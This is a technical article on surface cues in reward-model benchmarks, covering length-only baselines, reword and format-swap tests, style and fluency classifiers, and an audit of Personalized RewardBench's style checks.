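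On RewardBench as a whole, these models' preference for length appears to have lowered their accuracy. This fits Lambert and colleagues' design of the benchmark, in which chosen responses were usually no longer than rejected ones and the shorter solution in maths pairs tended to be right. By the formula, if 40% of pairs are aligned and a reward model scores 30 points higher on those than on the rest, its overall score is 3 points lower than under equal weighting.

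The gain could also come from another artifact. The method fits one curve to the whole benchmark, but a reward model may favour length much more in chat than in maths, as InternLM2-20B-Reward does on RM-Bench. Subtracting a curve that mostly reflects chat would then make the model favour shorter maths solutions, which would raise its RewardBench score without making it better at judging maths. The correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score across the whole benchmark from 0.29 to 0.02, but a model could still favour longer answers in some parts and shorter ones in others.

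Like the penalty that Zhao and colleagues used, the method also assumes that true quality is unrelated to length.

A benchmark's overall score can also hide large effects that cancel out. Consider a reward model that gets 90% of aligned pairs and 50% of conflicting pairs right, whatever the subject, on a benchmark that is half chat and half maths:

| Part | Aligned pairs | Reported accuracy | Equally weighted accuracy | Effect of the cue |
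|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80% | 82% | 70% | +12 points |
| Maths | 20% | 58% | 70% | −12 points |
| Whole benchmark | 50% | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The overall score is fair, but the separate scores give the false impression that the model is much better at chat than at maths. Starling-RM-7B, which scored much higher on RewardBench's Chat pairs than on its maths pairs, looks like an extreme case. Removing the length effect from such a model would probably help in maths and could hurt in chat, so a gain of 3 points over the whole benchmark is consistent with length having raised scores on some parts.

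### Rewording the benchmark

Researchers can also find out how much of a score depends on surface cues by changing the surface of the text without changing which answer is better. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of rewrite to RewardBench. Some are mechanical, such as putting quotation marks around each text or a space on either side of every punctuation mark. Others imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases by a language model and repeated translation into Spanish and back. A third group targets code, maths or safety. All ten models tested, which were among the highest-scoring on RewardBench, lost accuracy, in many cases falling below 50%. The order of the seven models that give numerical scores also changed, and the one that led on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 rewrites.

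One of the maths rewrites directly measures an artifact in RewardBench. In every maths pair, the chosen solution puts its final answer in a box, using a command from the typesetting system LaTeX, while the rejected solution puts it under the heading "Answer". Wu and colleagues found that swapping the two formats without changing the mathematics could lower accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

The format points to the right solution in every original pair and to the wrong one in every swapped pair, so these figures are $A_{\text{al}}$ and $A_{\text{con}}$ for the same set of problems. Their average is about 84%, so the answer format added about 11 points to the original score. The remaining 84% doesn't necessarily reflect mathematical skill, because the swap doesn't change the difference in length between the human and machine solutions or anything else about how they are written.

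Other rewrites reveal a weakness without showing that it affected the original score. In one, every line of the correct program ends with the comment "# bad" and every line of the wrong program with "# good". Both programs still run as before, so a reward model whose preference changes is relying on the comments. But RewardBench's programs have no such comments, so this reliance can't have raised any model's original score.

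To study how much accuracy fell in each category, the researchers trained a reward model in the standard way on HelpSteer2, a public set of rated conversations. They calculated its average accuracy differently from RewardBench, so the figures aren't comparable with scores on the RewardBench leaderboard.

| RewardBench category | Original pairs | After all rewrites | Fall from paraphrasing alone |
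|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 points |

The paraphrasing results are the most informative about wording. Llama 3 70B rewrote both responses in each pair, which should reduce the difference between the two writers' styles. Chat accuracy fell by only 5 points, so phrasing probably explains only a small part of this reward model's 93.6%, although a paraphrase can keep the length and structure of the original. Some of the drop may also reflect real changes in quality, because a paraphrase can fix a fault in the rejected response or introduce one into the chosen response.

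The researchers then trained a second model with a penalty for giving a response and its paraphrase different scores. It was slightly less accurate than the standard model on the original Chat pairs (90.5% against 93.6%) but more accurate after the rewrites (82.6% against 78.3%). Choosing the model with the higher original RewardBench score would therefore have meant choosing the one whose accuracy fell more when the wording changed. When each model picked the best of 64 responses or supplied responses for further training, a language model judge preferred the second model's results in every comparison, in up to 59% of cases.

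## Testing a benchmark with a length-only rule

A length-only rule always picks the response with more tokens, regardless of content. If it scores well above or well below 50% on a benchmark, length predicts the labels. Running it takes seconds and needs no reward model. It can also reveal length cues that don't show up in average lengths like those Lambert and colleagues charted for RewardBench.

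### The procedure

1. Count the tokens in the full text of every response with one tokenizer, leaving out the prompt.
2. For each subset, calculate the pairwise accuracy of "pick the longer" and "pick the shorter".
3. Give half a point for a pair of equal lengths.
4. Put a 95% confidence interval around each accuracy.
5. Fit a length threshold on half of the prompts and score it on the other half.
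6. Report each reward model's accuracy on the conflicting pairs, and how many there are.

If a length-only rule earns half a point when both answers are the same length, the accuracies of picking the longer answer and picking the shorter one add up to 100%. Under this scoring, picking the longer program gets about 51% on RewardBench's code pairs, assuming that bugs that substitute code leave the length unchanged. Counting those ties as errors would lower the score to 20%, which could be mistaken for strong evidence that the shorter program is usually right.

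Truncation can create ties that aren't in the data. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained small classifiers on a language model's internal states to predict which of two replies a person preferred. An earlier version of the paper cut off the end of long conversations, the only part where the two members of a pair differ. This made 7.7% of the held-out pairs identical, and that version counted them as errors. Correcting the truncation raised one classifier's accuracy by four to five points.

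For a rule that scores near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±10 points with 95 pairs, ±4 with 500 and ±1 with 8,000. If pairs share a prompt, they aren't independent, and this calculation makes the interval too narrow. A bootstrap over prompts avoids the problem by repeatedly resampling the prompts with replacement and measuring how much the accuracy varies.

A confidence interval covers only random sampling error. In the first version of Kirin's paper, people preferred the reply with the larger norm (roughly, the larger internal state) in only 43% of 500 pairs. On the full test set of 8,552 pairs, the figure was 52.3%. A random sample of 500 would rarely be that far off, so the sample may have been unrepresentative. Counting tokens takes so little compute that a length-only test can use every pair.

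The threshold in step 5 catches length cues that both simple rules miss. Suppose a script makes half of the rejected responses by cutting the chosen response to half its length, and the other half by padding it to three times its length. Picking the longer response is right for every truncated pair and wrong for every padded one, and picking the shorter response does the opposite, so both rules score 50%. A rule that picks the longer response unless it is more than 2.5 times as long as the other gets every pair right. Finding that threshold requires trying many values, and the best value's score on the pairs used to choose it is partly luck. Scoring it on other prompts removes that advantage.

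When a prompt has three rejected responses, as most do in the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, the rule is to pick the longest of the four responses, and the baseline is the 25% expected from random guessing.

### Two subsets that cancel out

Step 2 uses a separate score for each subset because opposite length cues can cancel out in a combined score. For example, a hypothetical benchmark has a chat subset and a maths subset. In the chat subset, most rejected responses are truncated. In the maths subset, the shorter solution is usually right, as in RewardBench's maths subset.

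| Subset | Pairs | Pick the longer | Pick the shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 200 | 180 right (90%) | 20 right (10%) |
| Maths | 200 | 20 right (10%) | 180 right (90%) |
| Whole benchmark | 400 | 200 right (50%) | 200 right (50%) |

A rule that picks the longer response in chat and the shorter one in maths gets 360 of the 400 pairs right, or 90%. Testing a single length rule on the whole benchmark would miss this, because that rule would score 50%, the same as chance, with an interval of 45% to 55%.

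A reward model can learn such a rule because its input includes the prompt as well as the response. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) built a reward model designed to adjust for length in this way. One component scores quality, another scores length, and a third uses the prompt to set how much the length score counts.

The subsets should therefore separate methods of making wrong responses as well as topics. In very small subsets, though, luck can again produce a high score. With 20 pairs and no real cue, the better of the two simple rules still scores 65% or more about a quarter of the time. Choosing the direction on some prompts and scoring it on others helps here too.

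### Adjusting a score for the baseline

Once the length rule's accuracy is known, it is natural to ask how much a reward model adds to it. With $A$ for the reward model's accuracy and $B$ for the accuracy of the better length rule, the baseline-adjusted score is

$$\frac{A - B}{1 - B}.$$

A reward model that scores 96% where the length rule scores 90% gets 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6, because it gains six of the ten percentage points between the rule's score and 100%. A result of 0 means the model does no better than the rule, and 1 means it gets every pair right. Against a baseline of 50%, the same 96% would give 0.92.

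It is tempting to read 0.6 as meaning that the model judged 60% of the pairs by their content, but the score doesn't show this. Take 1,000 pairs, 900 aligned and 100 conflicting, and two very different reward models:

| Reward model | Aligned pairs right | Conflicting pairs right | Accuracy | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows length in all but 60 pairs | 900 | 60 | 96% | 0.6 |
| Ignores length and judges content in every pair | 864 | 96 | 96% | 0.6 |

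The first model may have looked at content in only 6% of the pairs, while the second did so in all of them.

What the adjusted score does give is a lower limit. If longer responses are usually right and there are no ties, $B$ is the share of aligned pairs. A reward model can't get more than all of those right, so

$$A \le B + (1-B)\,A_{\text{con}}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad A_{\text{con}} \ge \frac{A-B}{1-B}.$$

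With 96% against 90%, accuracy on the conflicting pairs is at least 60%, and it could be anything from there to 100%.

The score can also be unfair to a model that ignores length. If the length rule is right 90% of the time and such a model is right 85% of the time on every kind of pair, the model scores −0.5 and the rule scores 0. If the rule is right every time, as it would be on a benchmark whose wrong answers were all made by truncation, the formula divides by zero.

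Zhao and colleagues' results show how much the adjusted score can miss. Besides their own method, they tried two other corrections on Gemma 2 9B with the same test set, where the length rule scores 58%.

| Training method | All pairs | Adjusted score | Conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.4% | 0.20 | 47.6% |
| Subtracting a fixed amount per token | 67.3% | 0.22 | 51.8% |
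| ODIN, which separates length from quality | 67.8% | 0.23 | 56.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues' three-stage method | 67.3% | 0.22 | 66.4% |

The fixed penalty and the three-stage method have the same adjusted score, but their accuracies on conflicting pairs differ by almost 15 points. The adjusted score depends only on $A$ and $B$, so it can't distinguish two models with the same overall accuracy. Someone who has run the length rule already knows which pairs conflict and can report accuracy on them directly.

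### Measured length baselines

On human preference data, the length rule can be close to useless. Kirin tested it on 8,000 held-out pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences, using other pairs to set the direction of each rule. Picking the longer reply scored 51.8%. Picking the one with the larger norm scored 52.9%, as did a small statistical model combining length and norms. Classifiers that read the internal states more fully reached about 61% to 65%, so length alone can't explain their results.

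The 58% in Zhao and colleagues' test set also comes from Anthropic's data, but from a different selection. A baseline measured on one version of a dataset may therefore be wrong for another.

A length baseline near 50% doesn't rule out other simple cues. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) also used HH-RLHF. They gave ten models four extra measurements of each response: its length, whether it was a refusal, its toxicity and its similarity to the prompt. The models' scores for distinguishing chosen from rejected responses rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where guessing scores 0.5. Each measurement had only a weak effect alone, but combinations influenced what the models learned. Some of these cues are legitimate, since a response should be relevant to the prompt.

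Length-only scores seem to be rarely published for data with synthetic wrong answers. Benchmark makers more often publish average lengths. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues reported how a "pick the longer" rule scored on their three datasets. Only one of these, RLCD, has synthetic wrong answers, and it is a training set rather than a benchmark.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Pick the longer | Reward model | Adjusted score |
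|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | human annotators | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.13 |
| Stack | upvotes | 59.6% | 70% | 0.26 |
| RLCD | prompts for good and bad replies | 63.1% | 80% | 0.46 |

RLCD has the strongest length cue of the three, as one might expect of synthetic data, but 63.1% is far below the near-perfect score that truncation would produce. Its reward model also has the highest adjusted score, even though that model's scores followed length almost as closely as the WebGPT model's. The adjusted scores are approximate because the two accuracies in each row may not come from exactly the same pairs.

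The same researchers also ran the rule on groups of training pairs. They trained each reward model for several passes through the data and recorded how much higher it scored the chosen response than the rejected one. The average lead was close to zero for most pairs. Where the model was confident and right, the chosen response was usually longer. Where it was confident and wrong, the rejected response was nearly always longer. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, where the rule is right in only 55.7% of all pairs. A weak cue in the data can therefore account for a large share of a reward model's confident decisions, and sorting pairs by the size of the lead is an easy way to check for this.

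*PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, reports how length relates to a reward model's choices instead of a benchmark's labels. Yin and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 5,000 prompts and had the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B pick the best. It picked the longest for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The picked responses averaged 5,343 characters and the rejected ones 4,969, a difference of 7.5%. Yin and colleagues conclude that length is not the dominant factor in the reward model's decisions.

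The 30.8% figure is for a choice among five responses, so it isn't comparable with the pairwise figures above, and it makes the preference for length look weaker than it is. If lengths and scores for the same prompt roughly follow normal distributions, 30.8% corresponds to the longer response winning about 59% of randomly chosen pairs. For preference training, the PiKa dataset pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. On the same assumption, the longer response would be the chosen one in about 68% of those pairs. Pairing the extremes turns a moderate preference for length into a stronger cue in the training data.

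### The objection that length is part of quality

If people want longer responses, a length-only rule may score well because length reflects quality, not because the benchmark is flawed. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this. The researchers analysed 29,347 responses from 21 language models, which 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023. Each person saw up to four responses to the same prompt, so the researchers could compare responses while holding the prompt and rater constant.

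Of the twelve features they measured, length had the strongest association with the ratings. Responses one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher on average, after controlling for the other features, the model that wrote the response and its position on the screen. Relevance to the prompt came second, at 3.69 points. These are correlations, and longer responses may have been better in ways the other features didn't capture. The responses were short, with a median of 57 words, so the result may not extend to responses of a thousand words or more.

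The preference for length was stronger for longer prompts and in conversations about controversial topics. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight.

Bu and colleagues make this variation the basis of their argument that reward models should take length into account, but by an amount that depends on the request. They contrast "Explain to me like I'm five", where they expect people to want detail, with a specific question about what makes garlic spicy, where a direct answer is enough. (The first example is debatable, since an explanation for a five-year-old might well be short.)

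On WebGPT, their adaptive reward model agreed with the human labels in 63.2% of pairs. Ordinary training reached 62.2%, and two methods that suppress the effect of length on every prompt reached 59.1% and 57.9%. This suggests that removing length altogether discards information that helps predict people's choices. It is weaker evidence that the right length depends on the request, because the researchers divided their test pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" by comparing the lengths of the two responses, not by examining the prompts. A separate analysis of posts from several online forums is more relevant to that claim. The correlation between length and human ratings varied by forum, and the adaptive model's reliance on length followed those differences more closely than the other models' did.

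The objection is therefore reasonable when a benchmark tests how well a reward model predicts people's preferences. If people do choose the longer response 58% of the time, a length-only rule's score of 58% accurately reflects their preferences, and forcing it down to 50% would make the benchmark less faithful to them.

In a test of correctness, unlike a test of preference, people's preferences don't decide which answer is right. A response claiming that a leap year has 364 days is wrong whether it is six words long or fifteen. If a length-only rule scores 90% on such a test, a reward model can also score 90% using length alone, so its score is weak evidence that it can recognise errors.

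Checking a benchmark for length cues is more important because people tend to like longer responses. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that participants also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, though the study didn't check whether they were. If people partly judge accuracy by length, a reward model trained on their choices may learn to do the same, and a test of correctness should be able to reveal it.

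Real mistakes may also differ in length from right answers, for instance if a model that can't solve a problem tends to give up early. Matching the lengths in every pair would then make the benchmark less typical of the responses a reward model has to score. The benchmark's makers can keep the natural pairs as long as they publish the length baseline and report accuracy on the conflicting pairs separately.

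When a prompt sets a length, meeting it is part of a correct answer. If every prompt sets a maximum of 50 words and every rejected response is too long, always picking the shorter response scores 100%. If the benchmark adds an equal number of prompts that set a minimum of 400 words, with rejected responses that are too short, always picking the shorter response and always picking the longer one each score 50%. A reward model then has to use the prompt's length requirement to do better.

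## Testing a benchmark with style and fluency classifiers

A length-only rule tests for one known cue, but a trained classifier can find cues that nobody had thought of. The tester gives the classifier surface features of each response, such as word frequencies or punctuation, and it learns from labelled examples which features go with the chosen response. If it then does well on new examples, style predicts the labels.

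### Classifiers that read half the question

Researchers developed this test for natural language inference, the two-sentence task that Ravuru and Srivastava studied. The first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, and otherwise "contradiction" or "neutral". The hypothesis alone shouldn't be enough to determine the label.

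In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone, without the premises. On SNLI, a large dataset built from photo captions, the classifier got 67.0% right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which has more varied text, it got 53.9% and 52.3% right on two test sets, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

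The cues came from the way people wrote the hypotheses. Crowd workers received a premise and had to write one entailed, one neutral and one contradictory sentence. Words such as "nobody" and "never" were an easy way to contradict the premise. Neutral sentences often gained a reason or purpose, which made them longer, and half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral. The instructions may also have introduced cues. Their sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the words most typical of entailments. A language model shown examples of planted errors could similarly repeat features of those examples in the errors it writes.

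Gururangan and colleagues then split the test examples into those the classifier had labelled correctly ("easy") and the rest ("hard"). Of the models they tested that read both sentences, the best scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, and the hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six. On one of them, SPR, it scored 86.6%, while the best published system at the time that read both sentences scored 80.6%.

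On another dataset, DPR, it scored 50.0%, no better than chance. Each DPR hypothesis replaces a pronoun with the right noun or the wrong one, a small edit that leaves few traces of style. But a person can often label these hypotheses without the premise. In one, people raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves, which is implausible. A current language model would probably score well above 50% by judging content. A baseline's score therefore depends on its classifier's knowledge, and with a strong classifier, the baseline can stop being a test of surface cues.

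### What a failed baseline can miss

A high score from such a baseline reveals a cue, but a dataset can still contain cues when the score is near chance. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by building a dataset with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. When the premise contained A, B in the hypothesis meant entailment and F meant contradiction. When the premise contained C, B meant contradiction and F meant neutral. Neither code word predicts the label by itself, so a classifier that reads only one sentence can't do better than chance, while one that reads both can score 100% without understanding either sentence.

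They found a milder version in SNLI itself. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 70.1%, and adding one word, the last noun of the premise, raised its score to 74.6%, which removes 15% of the errors. For instance, the word "camera" helped the classifier label a hypothesis about a crying boy as a contradiction, because premises ending in "camera" often described someone smiling.

Reward benchmarks can contain the same kind of hidden cue. Suppose the benchmark makers produce each rejected response by having a model answer a slightly different prompt. Both responses are then good answers to the prompts that produced them, so a classifier given only the responses may score 50%. A script that counts the words each response shares with the original prompt might still pick the chosen one most of the time. At least one baseline should therefore mechanically compare each response with the original prompt.

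### Baselines for a reward benchmark

Several baselines together cover more cues than any one of them:

| Baseline | What it measures | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | frequency of grammatical words such as "the", "but" and "you" | a writer's habits, hedging, direct address | layout and facts |
| Style counts | length, sentence length, variety of vocabulary, punctuation | terse, padded or choppy writing | the particular words used |
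| Formatting marks | bold text, lists, headings, emojis, links | a layout more common on one side | differences in plain prose |
| Fluency | average probability of each token under a small language model | shuffled text, words swapped by a script | errors in fluent prose |
| No prompt or a wrong prompt | the score a response gets without its own prompt | anything the response gives away by itself, including false statements | whether the response fits its prompt |

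Classifiers that use whole words or short strings of letters are often more accurate than those that use function words, but they can learn topics and facts as well as style. If such a classifier scores well, the tester has to check which words it relies on.

For fluency, the usual measure is the average log-probability of the $T$ tokens in response $y$ under a language model $q$:

$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

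The baseline picks the response with the higher average log-probability per token. Using the total instead would favour shorter responses, because each extra token lowers the total. For example, a 40-token response averaging −2.0 per token has a total of −80, and a 60-token response averaging −1.8 has a total of −108. The baseline would then pick the shorter response even though the longer one is more fluent.

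This measure is good for detecting wrong answers made by automatic word replacement. Poliak and colleagues give an example from one dataset in which a script turned "the way the system works" into "the way the system creations". A language model would give "creations" a very low probability there. But a false date in a well-formed sentence might hardly change the average. The language model should be small, since a large one has learned many facts and may give false statements a lower probability because they are false. Text written by language models also tends to get higher probabilities than text written by people, so on pairs of human and machine answers this baseline may only detect which answer a machine wrote.

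All the trained classifiers need separate training and test sets, and splitting a prompt's responses between them can distort the score. Suppose each prompt has one chosen response and three rejected ones that repeat the same wrong date. If two of the rejected responses are in the training set and the third is in the test set, the classifier can recognise the date, and its score will be too high. With only one rejected response per prompt, the score can be too low, because the classifier may learn from the chosen response that the topic's words go with "chosen" and then misclassify the rejected one. Keeping all responses to a prompt in the same set prevents both problems. If users wrote several prompts each, the tester should keep each user's prompts together too.

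Splitting the data by writer can help show whether the classifier has learned to recognise particular writers or a trait that wrong responses share. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which tests AI judges that look for errors in the work of AI agents, describes earlier research that tested models on examples by annotators absent from the training data. Their writing lacks the training annotators' habits. If several models wrote a benchmark's rejected responses, a tester can likewise train the classifier without one model's responses and then test it on them. If accuracy fell to 50%, that would suggest the classifier had learned to recognise particular writers. The benchmark would still contain the cue, because its pairs come from those same writers.

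### Removing or replacing the prompt

A tester can check whether the responses alone give away the label by training a new scorer on them without the prompts, as in the inference datasets. Running an existing reward model without the prompts instead shows how much of that model's accuracy depends on knowing what the user asked.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) removed the question from reasoning problems and left the worked solution. This generally changed the reward models' scores less than keeping only the final answer did. The result doesn't prove that the models relied on surface cues, because a worked solution often restates the problem, and an arithmetic slip can be found in it without the question. A small change in scores also doesn't show whether the chosen response still scores higher than the rejected one.

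Pairwise accuracy without the prompt is the more useful figure for a benchmark. Its meaning depends on how the makers produced the wrong answers. If the rejected response states that a leap year has 364 days, a reward model can reject it on content without seeing the prompt. If the rejected response correctly answers a different question, the model needs the prompt to tell that it is wrong, so accuracy far above 50% without the prompt would suggest an artifact. RewardBench includes an LLMBar subset close to this design, with 134 pairs in which the rejected response answers a similar prompt.

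Leaving the prompt blank has a drawback, because reward models rarely meet blank prompts in training and may score them erratically. *Poolwise* (2026), a study of how well reward models compare responses to different prompts, uses a range of substitutes:

- one fixed, generic instruction for every response
- four random prompts from the same data
- the four prompts nearest in wording or meaning
- four random prompts within 10% of the original's length
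- three related prompts that ask for something else
- three rewordings of the original prompt

If a score falls with a random prompt but not with a near one, the reward model probably checks the topic and little else. Rewording the prompt shows how much scores change when the request stays the same. *Poolwise* measures changes in scores, but the same substitutions would work for pairwise accuracy if both responses in a pair received the same false prompt.

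The opposite of a prompt-free scorer would measure only whether a response fits its prompt. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to this. A decoder reconstructs the prompt's representation from a language model's internal representation of the response, and a small error counts as a good fit. On 300 pairs about helpfulness, mathematics and safety, it scored the chosen response above a version rewritten in another style up to 87.7% of the time, but above the rejected response only about half the time.

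The result near 50% suggests that the rejected responses in these pairs fit the prompt's topic about as well as the chosen ones, so matching topics is not a shortcut. Safety pairs may lower the figure, since a proper refusal can score as off-topic on the measure, as Lu and colleagues note.

### From single responses to pairs

A style classifier usually labels one response at a time, while a reward model compares two, so their accuracies aren't comparable, and the difference favours the reward model. If a classifier gives both responses in a pair a probability above 50% of being the chosen one, it mislabels one of them. Picking the response with the higher probability may still select the right response.

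With some assumptions, one figure converts into the other. Suppose the classifier's scores for chosen and rejected responses follow normal distributions with the same spread $\sigma$ and averages $d\sigma$ apart. With a cutoff halfway between the averages, it labels single responses correctly with probability $a = \Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two scores in a pair are independent, their difference has a spread of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so the chosen response scores higher with probability $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$. Putting the two together gives

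$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(a)\big).$$

An accuracy of 60% on single responses becomes 64% on pairs, 65% becomes 71%, and 80% becomes 88%.

In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) studied the story cloze task, in which a system reads four sentences of a story and picks the right ending from two options. The task's makers had taken care to avoid surface cues. The same person wrote both endings for a story, and nine baselines had scored near chance.

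Schwartz and colleagues trained a classifier on the length of an ending, its word sequences and its four-letter strings, without showing it the story. It labelled 64.5% of single endings correctly. The same classifier chose correctly in 72.4% of pairs, close to the best published result at the time, whereas the formula predicts 70.0%. The small excess may be partly chance, but it could also arise because endings by the same author for the same story share some features. Those features cancel out in a comparison, which makes the remaining difference easier to detect. A correlation of about 0.2 between the scores of the two endings would be enough to explain the excess.

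Writing a deliberately wrong ending changed how people wrote. The wrong endings used fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates", while the right ones showed more enthusiasm. So two responses by the same writer may still differ in style, because writing a right answer and writing a wrong one are different tasks. A fluency baseline would have missed most of these differences. A small language model that picked the more probable ending, given the story, scored only 55%. Dividing that probability by the ending's probability without the story raised the score to 67.7%, but this ratio measures how well the ending follows from the story more than how fluent it is.

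### The audit of Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes an unusually full audit of this kind. The benchmark tests whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular user. It has 2,830 pairs of responses, one pair per user, in three areas: arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with a list of things its user wanted covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses, with instructions to satisfy the list in the chosen response and avoid it in the rejected one.

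This design rules out the easy cue of a weaker writer, but as with the story endings, one writer performs two tasks. Ma and colleagues ran three checks and concluded that their construction "introduces no exploitable stylistic shortcut".

They measured the word overlap between the two responses using ROUGE-1, which runs from 0 to 1. The average was between 0.39 and 0.41 in the three areas, which they take as a sign that the responses are close in style. They also compared each response with the user's list. Chosen responses overlapped with it 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as rejected ones, so the pairs differ in what they cover.

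The overlap between responses is harder to interpret. Two answers to the same question share words because they share a topic, and Ma and colleagues don't report a baseline, such as the overlap between two chosen responses to the same question. High overlap wouldn't rule out a surface cue either, since a truncated copy shares its words with the original but could still be identified by its length.

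The style classifiers were two logistic regressions, simple models that add up weighted features. One used the frequencies of 150 function words. The other used five style measures: token count, sentence count, average sentence length, vocabulary variety and punctuation density. Both were trained on 80% of the users and tested on the rest.

| Features | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
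| Function words | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Style counts | 62.4% | 63.3% | 64.9% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that style alone can't reliably separate the two kinds of response. But the features describe one text at a time, so the classifiers appear to have labelled single responses, while reward models choose between the two responses in a pair. The third column of the next table applies the formula to the better classifier in each area. Ma and colleagues don't make this conversion, so it is an independent calculation from their results. It assumes that scores are normally distributed with equal spread and are independent within a pair. The last two columns cover the 17 general-purpose reward models and prompted judges that Ma and colleagues tested.

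| Area | Better style classifier, single responses | Implied accuracy on pairs | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 65.0% | 71% | 64.8% | 72.4% |
| Lifestyle | 64.5% | 70% | 69.0% | 75.9% |
| Society | 64.9% | 71% | 68.5% | 75.5% |

On these assumptions, a classifier that uses only style would match or beat the typical reward model in all three areas. In arts, it would beat all but one of the 17 reward models.

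The estimate is rough because the test part has only about 150 to 215 pairs in each area. A single-response accuracy of 65% therefore has an interval of about ±5 points, and the implied pair accuracy could be between 64% and 77%. Picking the better of two classifiers also raises the estimate slightly, although the average of all six figures still converts to 69%. If the classifiers actually compared pairs, their accuracy is 61% to 65%, which is lower than most of the reward models' scores but clearly above 50%.

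Even a pair accuracy of 71% wouldn't show that any reward model uses these cues. The classifiers were trained on pairs from this benchmark, so they could learn whether each cue goes with correct or wrong answers. The general reward models weren't trained on these pairs, so the cues would raise their accuracy only if their own training had given them a preference in the same direction.

Reward models could also score above 50% by judging general quality well and ignoring style, because human raters gave the rejected responses slightly lower marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, by 0.27 to 0.67 points on a five-point scale. Ma and colleagues offer the related explanation that some of what individual users want is what most people want.

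The third check, paraphrasing, is the only one that bears on which cues reward models use. Qwen2.5 32B rewrote every response with new vocabulary and sentence structure but the same meaning. The accuracy of six reward models then changed by between −2.1 and +0.8 points. In the *reWordBench* experiments, paraphrasing lowered accuracy on RewardBench by 5 to 12 points. The much smaller changes here are good evidence that these six models don't depend heavily on exact wording.

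It is weaker evidence about style in general. A paraphrase can preserve length, number of sentences and tone, and Ma and colleagues report no style-classifier scores for the rewritten text. They do report that the overlap between chosen and rejected responses fell from 0.404 to 0.344, which they take to mean that paraphrasing erased any template. But lower overlap shows only that the two responses became less alike, not that the label became harder to predict from style.

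A stable average can also hide changes in individual pairs, since pairs that turn from right to wrong can be offset by others that turn the opposite way. The original accuracies in this check don't match those in the main results. The largest Skywork model averages 68.5% over the three areas in the main results but 62.0% here. Ma and colleagues don't explain this difference, which is three times the largest change from paraphrasing.

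A more direct check would use the split into easy and hard examples, comparing each reward model's accuracy on the held-out pairs the style classifier gets right with its accuracy on those the classifier gets wrong. A large gap would suggest that the reward model follows the same cues as the classifier, though content could also differ between the two groups. Little or no gap would support Ma and colleagues' conclusion better than their classifier scores do.

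### Changing one format at a time

Changing only one cue, as with the lengthened leap-year answer, can show whether a model uses that cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* tests AI judges this way by moving one cue in an agent's record while leaving the error in place.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used the same approach for formatting. They first counted formats in existing preference data. In 169,927 comparisons from AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge, 42.8% of preferred responses contained bold text, compared with 16.8% of the others. In about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, the figures were 7.6% and 4.5%.

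A trivial baseline could pick the response with bold text and guess when both or neither has it. Its accuracy would be 50% plus half the difference between these two rates, regardless of how often both responses in a pair have bold text. This baseline would score 63.0% on the AlpacaEval comparisons and 51.5% on the human votes. The same baseline using lists would score 55.9% and 53.6%, respectively. In these data, formatting therefore predicts GPT-4's choices better than people's, which matters for benchmarks whose labels come from a language model.

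Next, they removed a format from responses that contained it, making 200 pairs per format that were otherwise identical. A model with no preference would pick the formatted version in about 50% of pairs.

| Model | Picks bold text | Picks lists | Picks emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
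| OffsetBias-RM | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
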